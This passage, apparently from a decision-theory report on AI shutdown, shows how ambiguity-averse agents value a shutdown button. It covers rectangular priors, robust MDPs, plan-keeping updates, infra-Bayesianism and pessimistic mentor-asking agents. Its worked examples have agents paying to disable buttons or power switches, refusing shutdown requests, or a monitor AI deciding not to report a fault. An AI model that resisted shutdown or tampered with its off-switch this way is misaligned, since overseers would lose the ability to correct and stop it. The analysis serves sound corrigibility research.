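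The larger sacrifice makes sense if each step has its own unknown risk. Suppose a different person supervises each step, and each might press the button with probability 0.2. The agent's evidence then allows a 0.89 chance that at least one of them presses it, and its set of priors is already rectangular without being enlarged. Epstein and Schneider think consistency is natural when people describe uncertainty one step at a time, as here. Their example is a random walk in which the chance of moving up at each step lies somewhere in a fixed range.

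### Shutdown in robust Markov decision processes

Engineers who design agents encounter the same condition in Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the agent's state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Shutdown is an absorbing state, one the agent can never leave, and it brings no further reward.

A robust version of the model replaces each probability with a set of possible values. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) address the problem that the best policy may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which engineers can often estimate only roughly. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2005) assigns a set of probabilities to every state-action pair and proves that the main results of dynamic programming still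 hold if the sets are rectangular. This theory builds directly on the work of Gilboa and Schmeidler and of Epstein and Schneider.

Take an agent that earns 1 per step while it runs and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the press probability at each step is p, the value of running satisfies

V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − p) × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − p))

Without a button, V is 100. If p can be anything from 0.01 to 0.05 at each step, the robust agent uses 0.05 and values running at 16.8. An expected-utility agent that uses the midpoint, 0.03, values it at 25.2. The robust agent would therefore give up as much as 83.2 to get rid of the button, and the midpoint agent as much as 74.8. Equivalently, the robust agent would accept a wage of 0.17 per step instead of 1 if nobody could switch it off, and the midpoint agent would accept 0.25.

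Most of what the robust agent would give up has nothing to do with ambiguity. The agent cares about the distant future, so a small risk at every step adds up. With a discount factor of 0.9, running without a button is worth 10, and the robust agent would give up only 3.1 of that, or 31 per cent rather than 83. Making the agent less patient would reduce its resistance far more than removing its aversion to ambiguity.

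If the range stays the same at every step, the agent also learns nothing from survival. An overseer who pressed the button with probability 0.05 at each step would leave the agent running for 100 steps less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that has run for 100 steps therefore has good evidence that its overseers are more lenient than that, but it goes on using 0.05. Rectangularity doesn't require a fixed range. Epstein and Schneider let the ranges depend on past events, so a designer could narrow the range to between 0.01 and 0.02 after 100 steps. Running would be worth 33.6 from that point on. At the start it would still be worth only 16.8, because in the worst case the agent has little chance of lasting 100 steps. Learning could therefore make an agent that has been running for a while less concerned about shutdown, but it would hardly change how a new one behaves.

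### Less pessimistic sets and the trouble with computing them

Researchers on robust Markov decision processes usually assume sa-rectangularity, which *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) describes as letting an imaginary adversary pick the worst probabilities independently for every state and every action. This can make policies too conservative, so several researchers have proposed weaker conditions.

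Under s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but has to make one choice that covers all the actions in that state. Suppose an agent can work by method X or method Y. One kind of overseer presses the button with probability 0.4 after X and 0.1 after Y, and another kind does the reverse. If running is worth 10 and being shut down is worth 0, the agent values either method at 6. Under sa-rectangularity, tossing a coin between them is also worth 6, because the adversary can pick the worse overseer for each method. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary has to pick the same overseer for both methods. Either kind presses with probability 0.25 on average, so the coin toss is worth 7.5.

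A third condition, r-rectangularity, builds all the probabilities from a few underlying factors, so one overseer's habits could affect the agent in many states at once. Neither r-rectangularity nor s-rectangularity is a special case of the other.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a book-length introduction, also covers non-rectangular sets, including one called "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice". Such sets limit how many times the probabilities can depart from their usual values. In the ten-step job, suppose a press is normally impossible, but its probability might rise to 0.2 at one unknown step. The worst-case chance of a press is then 0.2, and the most the agent would give up for certain prevention is back to 2. If the probability might rise at two steps, the amount is 3.6. These amounts look more sensible than 8.9, but the agent can no longer treat each step on its own, since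 the worst case at one step depends on how many departures it has allowed for at the others. It may also plan to leave the button alone and then interfere halfway, as before.

Computation is the other obstacle. If the set is unrestricted, even finding a given policy's worst-case performance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The usual method repeats the backward recursion, and it works because each round shrinks the remaining error. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that this shrinking property fails without rectangularity.

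*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that s- and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming in general. Some other sets work under extra assumptions, but each of them then has a rectangular equivalent that gives every policy the same value. Suppose a single overseer presses the button with a constant but unknown probability between 0.01 and 0.05 at each step. This set isn't rectangular, because it leaves out an overseer who is strict at one step and lenient at the next. But the worst case for running is an overseer who is always strict, so running is worth 16.8 whether or not the probability can change between steps. A limit on the total chance of a press has no such equivalent, since taking the rectangular hull raises the agent's price from 2 to 8.9.

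### When the agent can change what it learns

A set can be rectangular for one schedule of news and not for another. In the request example, suppose the agent first learned from a technician whether there was a false alarm. The original set would then be rectangular, because the chance of a false alarm is exactly 1/3 however the remaining probability is split between faults and uneventful jobs. Epstein and Schneider point out that the hull built for the old schedule would not be rectangular for the new one.

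Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this a serious weakness. They complain, in a passage that Ceron and Vergopoulos quote, that a sensible theory of updating should still apply when the information changes slightly, not only in the cases where it works. This problem is more pressing for shutdown because the agent's own actions alter the schedule of information that the theorem takes as given. An agent that someone has switched off gets no more information, and one that has disabled its button may never receive a shutdown request.

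In the earlier case where faults are the documented state, an agent with a working button and the hull plans to comply, and its prospects are worth 1/3. If it instead disables the button before the job, no request reaches it and it learns nothing until the job is over. The original set is already rectangular for that schedule, and running throughout is worth 2/3. An agent that forms a separate hull for each schedule would therefore give up as much as 1/3 to disable the button, the same amount as the sophisticated agent without a rectangular set.

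The agent is now consistent, but it still has an incentive to tamper with the button. A robust Markov decision process would produce the same behaviour if the designer took the probabilities after each action directly from the records, because disabling the button would then lead to a good outcome with probability exactly 2/3.

A designer could instead make the agent judge every option by one hull, the one for a working button. That hull includes a prior in which every job has a fault, so disabling the button would be worth 0 and the agent would leave it alone. But the agent would also ignore a well-documented fault rate, even when no request could reach the agent. When false alarms are the documented state, the same policy would also stop it from giving anything up for an automatic cut-off, although overseers would like it to want one. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either approach,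 so the designer has to choose, and that choice determines whether the agent tampers with its button.

### Several agents with one overseer

The dependence on a schedule causes more trouble when several agents learn different things. Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, start with a two-player game. The first player chooses L, R or O, and O ends the game. After L or R, the second player chooses M or N without seeing which the first player chose. The second player is nearly sure of R, but allows a small probability ε that the first player does something else.

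| Second player's payoff | After L | After R | After O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| N | 101 | 100 | −1 |

Before the game, the second player's worst case is O, where M and N do equally well, so the player plans to choose M for its extra point against R. If the second player's turn comes, O is no longer possible and the worst case may be L, against which M yields nothing. If ε is above 1/102, the player then abandons the plan and chooses M with probability only 1/102. The hull removes this reversal, as it did for the shutdown request, by making the player plan from the start to choose M with that small probability.

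This remedy can fail with three players. Aryal and Stauber add a third player who learns about the first two players' moves on a different schedule. They assume that the second and third players hold the same beliefs about the first, and that the third player's beliefs about the other two are independent of each other. If the shared beliefs are rectangular for the second player, the third player's beliefs about the whole game are not rectangular. For some payoffs, the third player will then abandon a plan.

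A firm could create this situation by using one AI system to monitor another. The overseer is the first player, the working agent is the second, and the monitor, which is uncertain about both, is the third. If the two systems share a set of priors about the overseer that keeps the worker consistent, the monitor may intend to report a fault and later decide against it. Aryal and Stauber describe three responses: letting the players disagree about the first player, keeping to games in which the problem can't arise, or treating each player as a sophisticated planner who expects to change course. Disagreement would be easy to arrange between artificial agents, although two systems from the same developer, trained on the same records, would probably have similar beliefs.

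### Consistency under other rules

Rectangularity is a condition on sets of priors, but a similar condition applies to other ways of valuing ambiguous plans. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, call it generalised rectangularity. Leaving out discounting, it requires that

value of the plan now = one-step-ahead value of (value of the plan after each piece of news)

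For expected utility, this is the ordinary law of iterated expectations. In general, the agent must get the same answer whether it evaluates a plan all at once or evaluates each branch first and then combines the branches. Marinacci and colleagues use this as a test of dynamic consistency, which an agent fails if no one-step-ahead rule satisfies the equation.

The original request example fails the test. With false alarms documented, both plans are worth 1 if no request comes. After a request, the plan to comply is worth 0 and the plan to continue is worth 1/3. Yet in advance the agent values complying at 2/3 and continuing at only 1/3. Continuing is at least as good on both branches but has a lower value overall, which no sensible way of combining the branches could produce.

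Marinacci and colleagues also show that consistency limits an agent's attitude to ambiguity. They assume that the agent prefers any plan that brings more discounted utility in every state, and that its preferences are dynamically consistent and don't depend on its past consumption or the date. Adding the same utility to every outcome then never changes how cautious the agent is. Overseers could not change such an agent's caution about shutdown by giving it a fixed bonus that it kept whether or not they pressed the button. If the agent also likes hedging, it must follow a dynamic version of Maccheroni and colleagues' penalty rule.

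The smooth ambiguity rule allows even less freedom. When both the news and what follows it are ambiguous, consistency requires an exponential φ, but that is not enough. Savochkin and colleagues show that the agent's ranking of payoffs after an event must also not depend on how likely it thought the event was. This condition is hard to meet because a payoff after a request counts for more in the agent's overall prospects if requests are likely, and an agent with an exponential φ is more cautious when more is at stake. Its beliefs have to offset this extra caution exactly. In Savochkin and colleagues' example, the possible probabilities within an event are less spread out when the event is more likely. An agent's records about its overseers would match such a pattern only by coincidence, so a designer who chose the smooth rule to make the agent less extreme than a maxmin agent should still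 expect the agent to break some of its plans about shutdown.

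## Keeping the original plan without a rectangular set

A designer can make an ambiguity-averse agent consistent without changing its priors by giving up consequentialism. After a shutdown request, the agent still takes into account what would have happened without one. It carries out whichever plan it preferred at the start, even if that plan was to resist shutdown. The theories below are published, but nobody appears to have applied them to shutdown, so the shutdown examples are new.

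When several agents interact, keeping both consistency and consequentialism can rule out ambiguity aversion. Ellis (2018), in *On dynamic consistency in ambiguous games*, considers players who know their own type but not the others', and who initially differ only in their tastes. If every player satisfies both principles, they all act as if they maximised expected utility about each other's types. In such a game, an agent that didn't know whether its overseer was strict or lenient would behave as if it had a single probability for each.

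### Updating only some of the priors

In the request example, where exactly one job in three has a false alarm, the agent abandons its plan to comply because it updates every prior. Hanany and Klibanoff prevent this by updating only some of the priors, and the plan determines which ones. With b as the prior probability of a fault, their rule works as follows:

1. Find the priors that support the plan, meaning those under which an expected-utility agent would carry it out when the request comes. Complying is at least as good as continuing when b is 1/3 or more.
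2. Apply Bayes' rule to these priors. The probability of a fault after the request, b / (b + 1/3), then runs from 1/2 to 2/3.
3. Note the lowest value that complying has under any of them, which is 1/2, and drop every prior that gives complying a lower value after the request. Here this removes exactly the priors with b below 1/3.
4. Choose by the worst case over what is left. Complying is worth 1/2 and continuing is worth 1/3, so the agent complies.

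Hanany and Klibanoff prove that this is the largest set of priors a consistent agent can keep. It could also keep any closed, convex part of the range from 1/2 to 2/3. They assume that the agent can randomise, so complying must be worth at least 1/2, the value of tossing a coin. An agent that couldn't randomise could keep priors with b as low as 1/6, where complying and continuing are both worth 1/3 in the worst case.

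The agent may carry out its original plan without still strictly preferring it. Before the job, the plan to comply is worth 2/3 in the worst case, and the plan to toss a coin if asked is worth 1/2. After the request, under the largest set, both are worth 1/2, so the agent is willing to comply but is indifferent between the two plans. A smaller set would restore the strict preference in this example, but Hanany and Klibanoff show that no rule of this kind can do so in every problem.

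Which priors the agent can keep also depends on options it doesn't take. Suppose it could respond to a request by pausing, which is worth 0.6 whether or not it has a fault. Planning to pause is worth 0.6 in the worst case, so the agent still plans to comply. But a prior now supports complying only if it makes the probability of a fault at least 0.6 after the request, which requires b to be at least 1/2, so the agent has to drop more priors. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule can always keep a maxmin agent consistent unless it depends on the available options.

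This makes the agent's beliefs look like rationalisation, and Hanany and Klibanoff describe consistent updating as a way of supporting earlier choices. Suppose uneventful jobs are worth 0 rather than 1, so the agent plans to continue if asked. It then keeps the priors with b of at most 1/3. Two agents with the same evidence and the same request can therefore disagree about the alarm because they started with different plans. One puts the chance of a fault at 1/2 or more, and the other at 1/2 or less.

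An agent could also drop priors for the more familiar reason that they predicted the news badly. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach 2015) describes an agent that keeps a prior only if it made the news likely enough compared with the prior that made it most likely. In the request example, the probability of a request is b + 1/3, which is at most 1. If the agent requires at least two-thirds of that maximum, it keeps the priors with b of at least 1/3, the same ones Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps, and it complies. But Kovach's rule gives up dynamic consistency, because the agent keeps those priors whatever it planned. When uneventful jobs are worth 0, it plans to continue and then complies.

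Hanany and Klibanoff present their rule as a way to carry out resolute choice. The agent doesn't have to overrule its preferences to keep to its plan, because its updated preferences already favour the plan. Those preferences depend on the original plan and the options the agent had when making it, so an overseer who tests the agent by sending a request in the middle of a simulated job learns little unless the agent had the same options and made the same plan as it would in real use.

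### Infra-Bayesianism

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism, a maxmin theory for learning agents whose environment is too complex to model exactly. It keeps all the priors but attaches a number to each of them. Every member of the agent's set is a pair (m, c). The measure m gives each state a weight, like a probability except that the weights need not add up to 1, and c is a constant amount of utility. The agent values an option at

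V(option) = the minimum, over all pairs (m, c), of Σ m(s) · u(s) + c

where u(s) is the option's utility in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the start, the weights are ordinary probabilities and every constant is 0, so this is maxmin expected utility.

When news arrives, the agent takes each prior and removes the weight on the states that the news rules out. It then adds to that prior's constant the utility its plan would have produced in those states, weighted by their original probabilities. In the request example, an uneventful job is worth 1 and has a probability of 2/3 − b, so each constant rises by 2/3 − b. The table shows three of the priors after the request.

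| Prior probability of a fault | Weight on a false alarm | Weight on a fault | Constant | Comply | Continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Complying has a worst-case value of 2/3 and continuing has one of 1/3, the same as before the job, so the agent complies. With prior-by-prior updating, complying was worthless under the prior with no faults. Here, complying still has no value under that prior if the request has come, but uneventful jobs are also common under it, and the constant includes what the plan would have gained from them.

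The agent finally rescales its values so that getting 0 whatever happens after the news is worth 0, and getting 1 is worth 1. The full relation is

value of the plan before the news = A + P × value after the news

where A is the plan's value at the start if it brought nothing after the news, and P is how much that value would rise if it brought 1. In the request example A is 0 and P is 1, so the rescaling changes nothing. Since A and P are the same for every response to the request, the agent ranks the responses as it did before the job. This is why the update is dynamically consistent. It fails only if P is 0, in which case nothing the agent could do after the news would have affected the plan's value.

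An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need the constants, because under a single prior the utility from the other branch adds the same amount to every response and doesn't affect which is best. When there are several priors, that utility adds different amounts under different priors and can change which prior is the worst.

Infra-Bayesian updating also preserves more of the agent's original preferences than Hanany and Klibanoff's rule does. After the request, tossing a coin is still worth 1/2 and complying is still worth 2/3, so the agent still strictly prefers complying. Hanany and Klibanoff proved that no rule can always achieve this if the updated preferences must take the ordinary maxmin form, which uses only a set of probabilities. Infra-Bayesian preferences don't take that form because they also include the added constants.

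The constants are also a weak point, because the agent has to remember correctly what its plan would have secured. If it recorded uneventful jobs as worth 0 when they were worth 1, complying would be worth 0 in the worst case and the agent would refuse the request. An agent that forgot the plan, or that someone persuaded to misremember it, could stop obeying even if its priors and goals stayed the same.

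Infra-Bayesianism also lets an agent assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each with its own set of priors. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.05 to the hypothesis that its overseers will shut it down whatever it does. That hypothesis lowers the value of every action equally, so the agent chooses as if it were false. If the agent instead included the hypothesis in its set of priors without assigning it a probability, every action would be worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would have no reason to work, as under Wald's maximin. Infra-Bayesianism therefore avoids this problem only if the agent can assign probabilities to hypotheses under which its actions make no difference.

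### When an agent should defer to its earlier self

An obvious objection is that the agent's present view should count for more than its past view. If an agent that has received a request no longer cares what would have happened without one, it isn't clear why its view from before the job should prevail.

Kosoy replies that one could raise the same objection to Bayes' rule. Priors are subjective, so a Bayesian could also ask why its present beliefs should have any fixed relation to its earlier ones. We can still usefully ask what an agent would do if its earlier self could enforce its opinions on its later selves. A Bayesian would update by Bayes' rule, and an infra-Bayesian agent would use the update above. Kosoy also points out that researchers judge a learning algorithm by how well it does under its prior, so an algorithm meant to do well by that standard should stay consistent with its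 starting point.

This is a good reason for a designer to want consistency, since the designer chooses the starting point. It is a weaker reason for the agent, unless the agent already cares about what its earlier self wanted.

Kosoy allows an exception when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own. For example, an agent that runs computations may learn something about the world by thinking, and its beliefs about its environment may then change in ways the usual rule doesn't permit. The agent still can't predict these changes, because if it knew what it would come to believe, it would believe it already. If the agent treats the results of its computations as evidence, the usual rule applies again.

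The exception could help or harm overseers. If an agent begins with a plan to resist shutdown and later works out that the plan rests on a mistake, overseers would want it to act on the correction. But an agent that begins with a plan to comply could decide, after enough thought, that its early reasoning about shutdown was naive. Requiring changes to be unpredictable gives some protection because it rules out an agent that expects from the start to reason its way out of obeying, but it doesn't rule out one that does so unexpectedly.

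### Choosing the worst prior once

Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, proposes a simpler procedure, called model-based multiple priors. The agent has a model that tells it how likely the data are for each value of a parameter it never observes directly. It is sure of those likelihoods, but it has a set of priors over the parameter's values. At the start, it works out how well it could do under each prior and finds the least favourable one. From then on it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian with that prior.

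In the request example, the parameter is the rate of faults. If the prior probability of a fault is b, the plan to comply is worth 2/3 and the plan to continue is worth 1 − b. The best plan is therefore worth more than 2/3 when b is below 1/3, and exactly 2/3 otherwise. So every prior with b of at least 1/3 is least favourable, and Hanany and Klibanoff's rule keeps exactly these priors. An agent that settled on b = 1/2 would put the chance of a fault at 0.6 after the request, and would comply.

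If someone later offers the agent a choice it hadn't considered, Knox has it go back to the start and rank its options with the full set of priors. Suppose that after the request, the overseers unexpectedly let it pause instead, for a payoff of 0.63. An agent that stuck to b = 1/2 would value complying at 0.6, so it would pause. An agent that follows Knox goes back to the start and finds that pausing if asked is worth 0.63 in the worst case and complying is worth 2/3, so it complies.

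Knox argues that ignoring the branches that didn't happen can be unattractive for an ambiguity-averse agent. One example is Ellsberg's urn, where a rectangular set turns the known probability of red into a range. In the request example, an agent using the rectangular hull would value a prize of 1 for a false alarm at 1/9, the lowest probability of a false alarm in the hull. It would give up as much as 2/9 to swap that prize for a lottery with a known 1/3 chance of winning, even though tests have shown that a false alarm also has a 1/3 chance.

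Another of Knox's examples concerns the order of events. An agent will work two shifts, and the chance of an alarm on each is between 0.1 and 0.4. A prize of 1 might depend on an alarm on the first shift only, or on the second shift only.

| Prize for | Value if the rate is the same on both shifts | Value under a rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm on the first shift only | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| An alarm on the second shift only | 0.09 | 0.06 |
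| Either of the above, chosen by a coin toss | 0.09 | 0.075 |

If the agent believes the alarm rate is the same on both shifts, the two orders are equally likely under every prior, so it has no reason to care which one it bets on. Under the rectangular set, the rate can change between shifts, and can even depend on whether the first shift had an alarm, so the agent prefers to toss a coin to hedge against uncertainty about the order. Knox finds this preference odd, and it is odd for an agent with a single overseer of fixed habits. But if a different person supervised each shift, the agent would have a good reason to be uncertain about the order.

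The rectangular hull can also stop an agent from using what it learns. In Knox's investment example, an asset has either a 0.75 or a 0.25 chance of a high return in each of two periods, and the investor gives the better case a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Under Knox's theory, the least favourable probability of the better case is 0.5, and the investor stays out of the market at first, then buys the asset after a high return or bets against it after a low one. An investor who uses the hull never trades, and would need about 39 per cent more starting wealth to be as well off.

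These examples count against ignoring the unrealised branches, but mainly from the agent's or investor's point of view. Overseers have a different interest. When the fault rate is the documented one, an agent that ignores those branches obeys a shutdown request, while one that follows Knox's theory refuses it.

### Whose plan the agent protects

The three theories lead to the same behaviour in the request example and its variations. The table compares an agent that follows any of them with one that updates every prior and ignores what can no longer happen.

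| Documented rate | Value of an uneventful job | Plan before the job | Prior-by-prior agent, when asked | Plan-keeping agent, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1 | Comply | Continues | Complies |
| False alarms | 0 | Continue | Continues | Continues |
| Faults | 1 | Continue | Complies | Continues |
| Faults | 0 | Comply | Complies | Complies |

An agent that keeps to the plan obeys in the first row and disobeys in the third. In the third row, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule makes it drop the priors that would have led it to shut down, namely those under which false alarms are rare.

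Because the agent sticks to its plan, overseers can best influence it before the job. They can, for example, change what the agent gets if no request comes. When false alarms are documented, the plan to comply is worth 2/3 of the value of an uneventful job, and the plan to continue is worth 1/3. An agent that can't randomise therefore plans to comply whenever an uneventful job is worth more than 1/2. When faults are documented, the plans swap values, and the agent plans to comply only if an uneventful job is worth less than 1/2. Raising the reward for uneventful jobs would therefore favour compliance when false alarms are documented and continuing when faults are documented. A prior-by-prior agent that had already received a request would not respond to the raise in either case.

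Overseers could also screen agents by their plans. Suppose a request is certain to come, and the developers deploy an agent only if they predict, with 99 per cent accuracy, that it will comply. Complying after deployment is worth 0.8, refusing is worth 1, and staying undeployed is worth 0. The plan to comply is worth 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, and the plan to refuse is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. After deployment, an agent that treats its deployment as settled compares 0.8 with 1 and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the branch in which it would have stayed undeployed, so it complies. The method depends on the agent believing that its developers can predict it that well.

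Plan-keeping agents also value a working shutdown channel more than agents that expect to break their plans do. In the version of the example where an agent must decide whether to run even when no request comes, a plan-keeping agent would give up as much as 1/3 to repair a broken channel, the same as an agent that could bind itself.

Plan-keeping agents are also less likely to tamper with the button, but one that leaves a request button alone may still try to disable a power switch. When faults are documented, a plan-keeping agent, unlike a sophisticated one, would give up nothing to disable its button, because it can refuse the request. If the button cut its power automatically, the agent couldn't refuse. Leaving the button in place would then be worth 1/3 in the worst case and disabling it would be worth 2/3, so the agent would give up as much as 1/3 to disable it.

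### Whether there is a conflict at all

All these theories accept that a maxmin agent whose set of priors isn't rectangular must give up either consistency or consequentialism. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, disputes how decision theorists set up that choice. The standard definitions of consistency concern plans for contingencies that the theorist has fixed independently, but Hill argues that they should use the contingencies the agent itself envisages and plans for. Under this definition, Hill argues, ambiguity and dynamic consistency no longer conflict, and the criticisms of ambiguity models that rest on that conflict no longer apply.

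An earlier draft, *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity* (Hill, 2013), claims that consistency in this sense is compatible with consequentialism, and that the approach gives a principled reason for belief restrictions like Epstein and Schneider's. If so, rectangularity may follow from how an agent sees its own future, rather than being something a designer adds just to make the mathematics work.

In the shutdown case, suppose the agent planned separately for two contingencies, a shutdown request it has reason to believe and one it doesn't. The overseers think of both as one event, so they see an agent that promised to comply and then refused. By its own description of the situation, the agent may have followed its plan for a request it didn't believe.

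This may show that the agent is consistent, but it still hasn't shut down. It suggests that overseers who ask an agent about its plans should find out which situations it distinguishes, because an agent that says it will comply "if asked" may mean something narrower by "asked" than they do.

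## Worst-case training and tests of existing AI systems

Most of today's AI agents run on language models. Developers don't program a decision rule into these models, so one that chose like a maxmin agent would have learned to do so in training. Developers can use the worst case among the scores they train a model on, and theorists have designed an agent that chooses according to the worst case among its models of the world. Only the theorists' agent closely resembles those described so far, and it exists only as mathematics. Separate tests have found strong ambiguity aversion in some existing language models and resistance to shutdown in others.

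### Training on the lowest of several scores

Developers usually train language models partly on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so too much of this training produces answers that score well without being good. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes training several reward models and combining their scores. One version uses the lowest score, so a bad answer scores well only if every reward model overrates it.

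Suppose three reward models give a plain answer 6, 7 and 6, and a flashy one 9, 10 and 3. The average favours the flashy answer by 7.3 to 6.3, and the lowest score favours the plain one by 6 to 3. (The numerical examples in this section are new unless a source is named.)

Ensemble training takes the lowest score for each answer separately, whereas the worst-case rule over several utility functions judges whole plans. Suppose two reward models score one answer 8 and 2, and another 2 and 8. A coin toss between the answers is worth 5 under either model, but ensemble training scores both answers at 2, so the toss is worth only 2 and the language model gains nothing by hedging. It learns to maximise the average of a single cautious score, which is ordinary expected utility with a cautious utility function. This training does not determine how the model would treat an unknown probability that the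 shutdown button will be pressed.

This caution does not necessarily favour shutdown either. Suppose three reward models score stopping on request at 8, 8 and 1, with the low score coming from a model that penalises unfinished work, and all three score finishing the task before stopping at 3. Choosing the option with the highest minimum score then means finishing the task, even though stopping has the higher average.

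Comparisons between answers to the same prompt reveal only differences in score, so the zero point is a problem here too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which also takes a minimum over an ensemble, assumes that the answers in the data have an average score of zero for each prompt.

Ensembles also fail when all their members make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes a case in which training against an ensemble quickly made the outputs shorter and less likely to contain numbers, because the reward models all gave such outputs higher scores. A maxmin agent has the same problem if its set of priors leaves out the truth. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the compute that ensembles need by having the reward models share most of one network, but this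 may also lead them to share more mistakes.

### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent much closer to maxmin. It starts with a list of world-models, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and what rewards it will get. It gives each model a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

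1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.
3. It either follows that policy for one step or lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward the mentor would get. It asks when this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin. It also asks when its best policy has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible value.

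Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause any event that has not happened before. The agent's list contains a "trap" model for each such event, which matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No evidence can count against this model until the event occurs. While the model is in the agent's set, causing the event is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to describe the event, although recognising it must not take more computation than the agent's models allow. The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

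1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the trap model's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, keeping the risk below 1 per cent takes a β of 0.99999. Letting the mentor choose every action for a while could raise w, and at a w of 0.5 a β of 0.9995 would do.

In the long run, the agent gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor. For example, if heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But these results hold only in the limit, they assume that the agent's set of models includes the true world, and the calculation is intractable for any powerful agent. Limiting the set to plausible models seems important, since Cohen and Hutter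 report an earlier experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good.

Nobody appears to have applied the theorem to shutdown requests. The first time someone asks the agent to shut down, both obeying and refusing are unprecedented. If both trap models are in the set, every action is worth 0 and the agent asks its mentor. If the mentor has the agent obey, and the agent later restarts and continues earning rewards, then obeying has a precedent but refusing still doesn't. Tampering with the shutdown button would also be unprecedented.

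But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps its plans. In the earlier request example with documented false alarms, suppose the agent has two equally probable models. In the first, no job has a fault. In the second, every job without a false alarm has one. Both models are in the agent's set before the job, so it plans to comply. A request is three times as likely under the second model, so receiving one raises that model's probability to 0.75. An agent with β at 0.7 then considers only the second model and complies. The more pessimistic agent, with β at 0.95, is less reliable here because it keeps both models and continues working, unless it hands the choice to its mentor.

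Later work has concentrated on agents that ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either keep asking its mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in ordinary conditions, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can fall to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) shows how to convert any algorithm that performs well in the standard setting into one that avoids catastrophe.

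### Language models and Ellsberg's urn

Researchers have tested whether existing models dislike ambiguity by giving them Ellsberg-type choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models such as Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B a choice between a gamble with known 50/50 odds and a bet on an urn with unknown odds, at various stakes. Most models chose the known odds almost every time, far more often than people usually do. Sadness can make people more neutral about ambiguity, and one of two methods of steering the models towards sadness did the same to Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. The models in this group with 4 to 8 billion parameters are far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents.

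A model that always picks the known odds could be following almost any of the rules in this report. A maxmin agent would do so whether its range of probabilities for the urn were 0 to 1 or 0.49 to 0.51, so the result doesn't measure how ambiguity-averse the model is. An expected-utility agent would also do so if it suspected someone of rigging the urn. The model might also be repeating a textbook answer, since Ellsberg's urn is a standard example. Lowering the known odds until the model switches to the urn would reveal more. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a maxmin agent would switch at 0.4, and with a range of 0 to 1 it would prefer even a 1 per cent known chance to the urn.

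*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) similarly distinguishes giving human-like answers from valuing risks coherently when the structure of the problem changes. It uses the St Petersburg game, a bet with infinite expected value, because models have to name a price for it. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes an Ellsberg question and asks the model for a choice, its confidence and an explanation. The explanation may help, but it may not describe what produced the choice.

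Identifying an agent's decision rule is hard even with people. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested human choices against all the axioms of expected utility and found that the choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known. Unknown odds left more room for other rules, but how well each rule fitted varied considerably between subjects.

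### Experiments on resistance to shutdown

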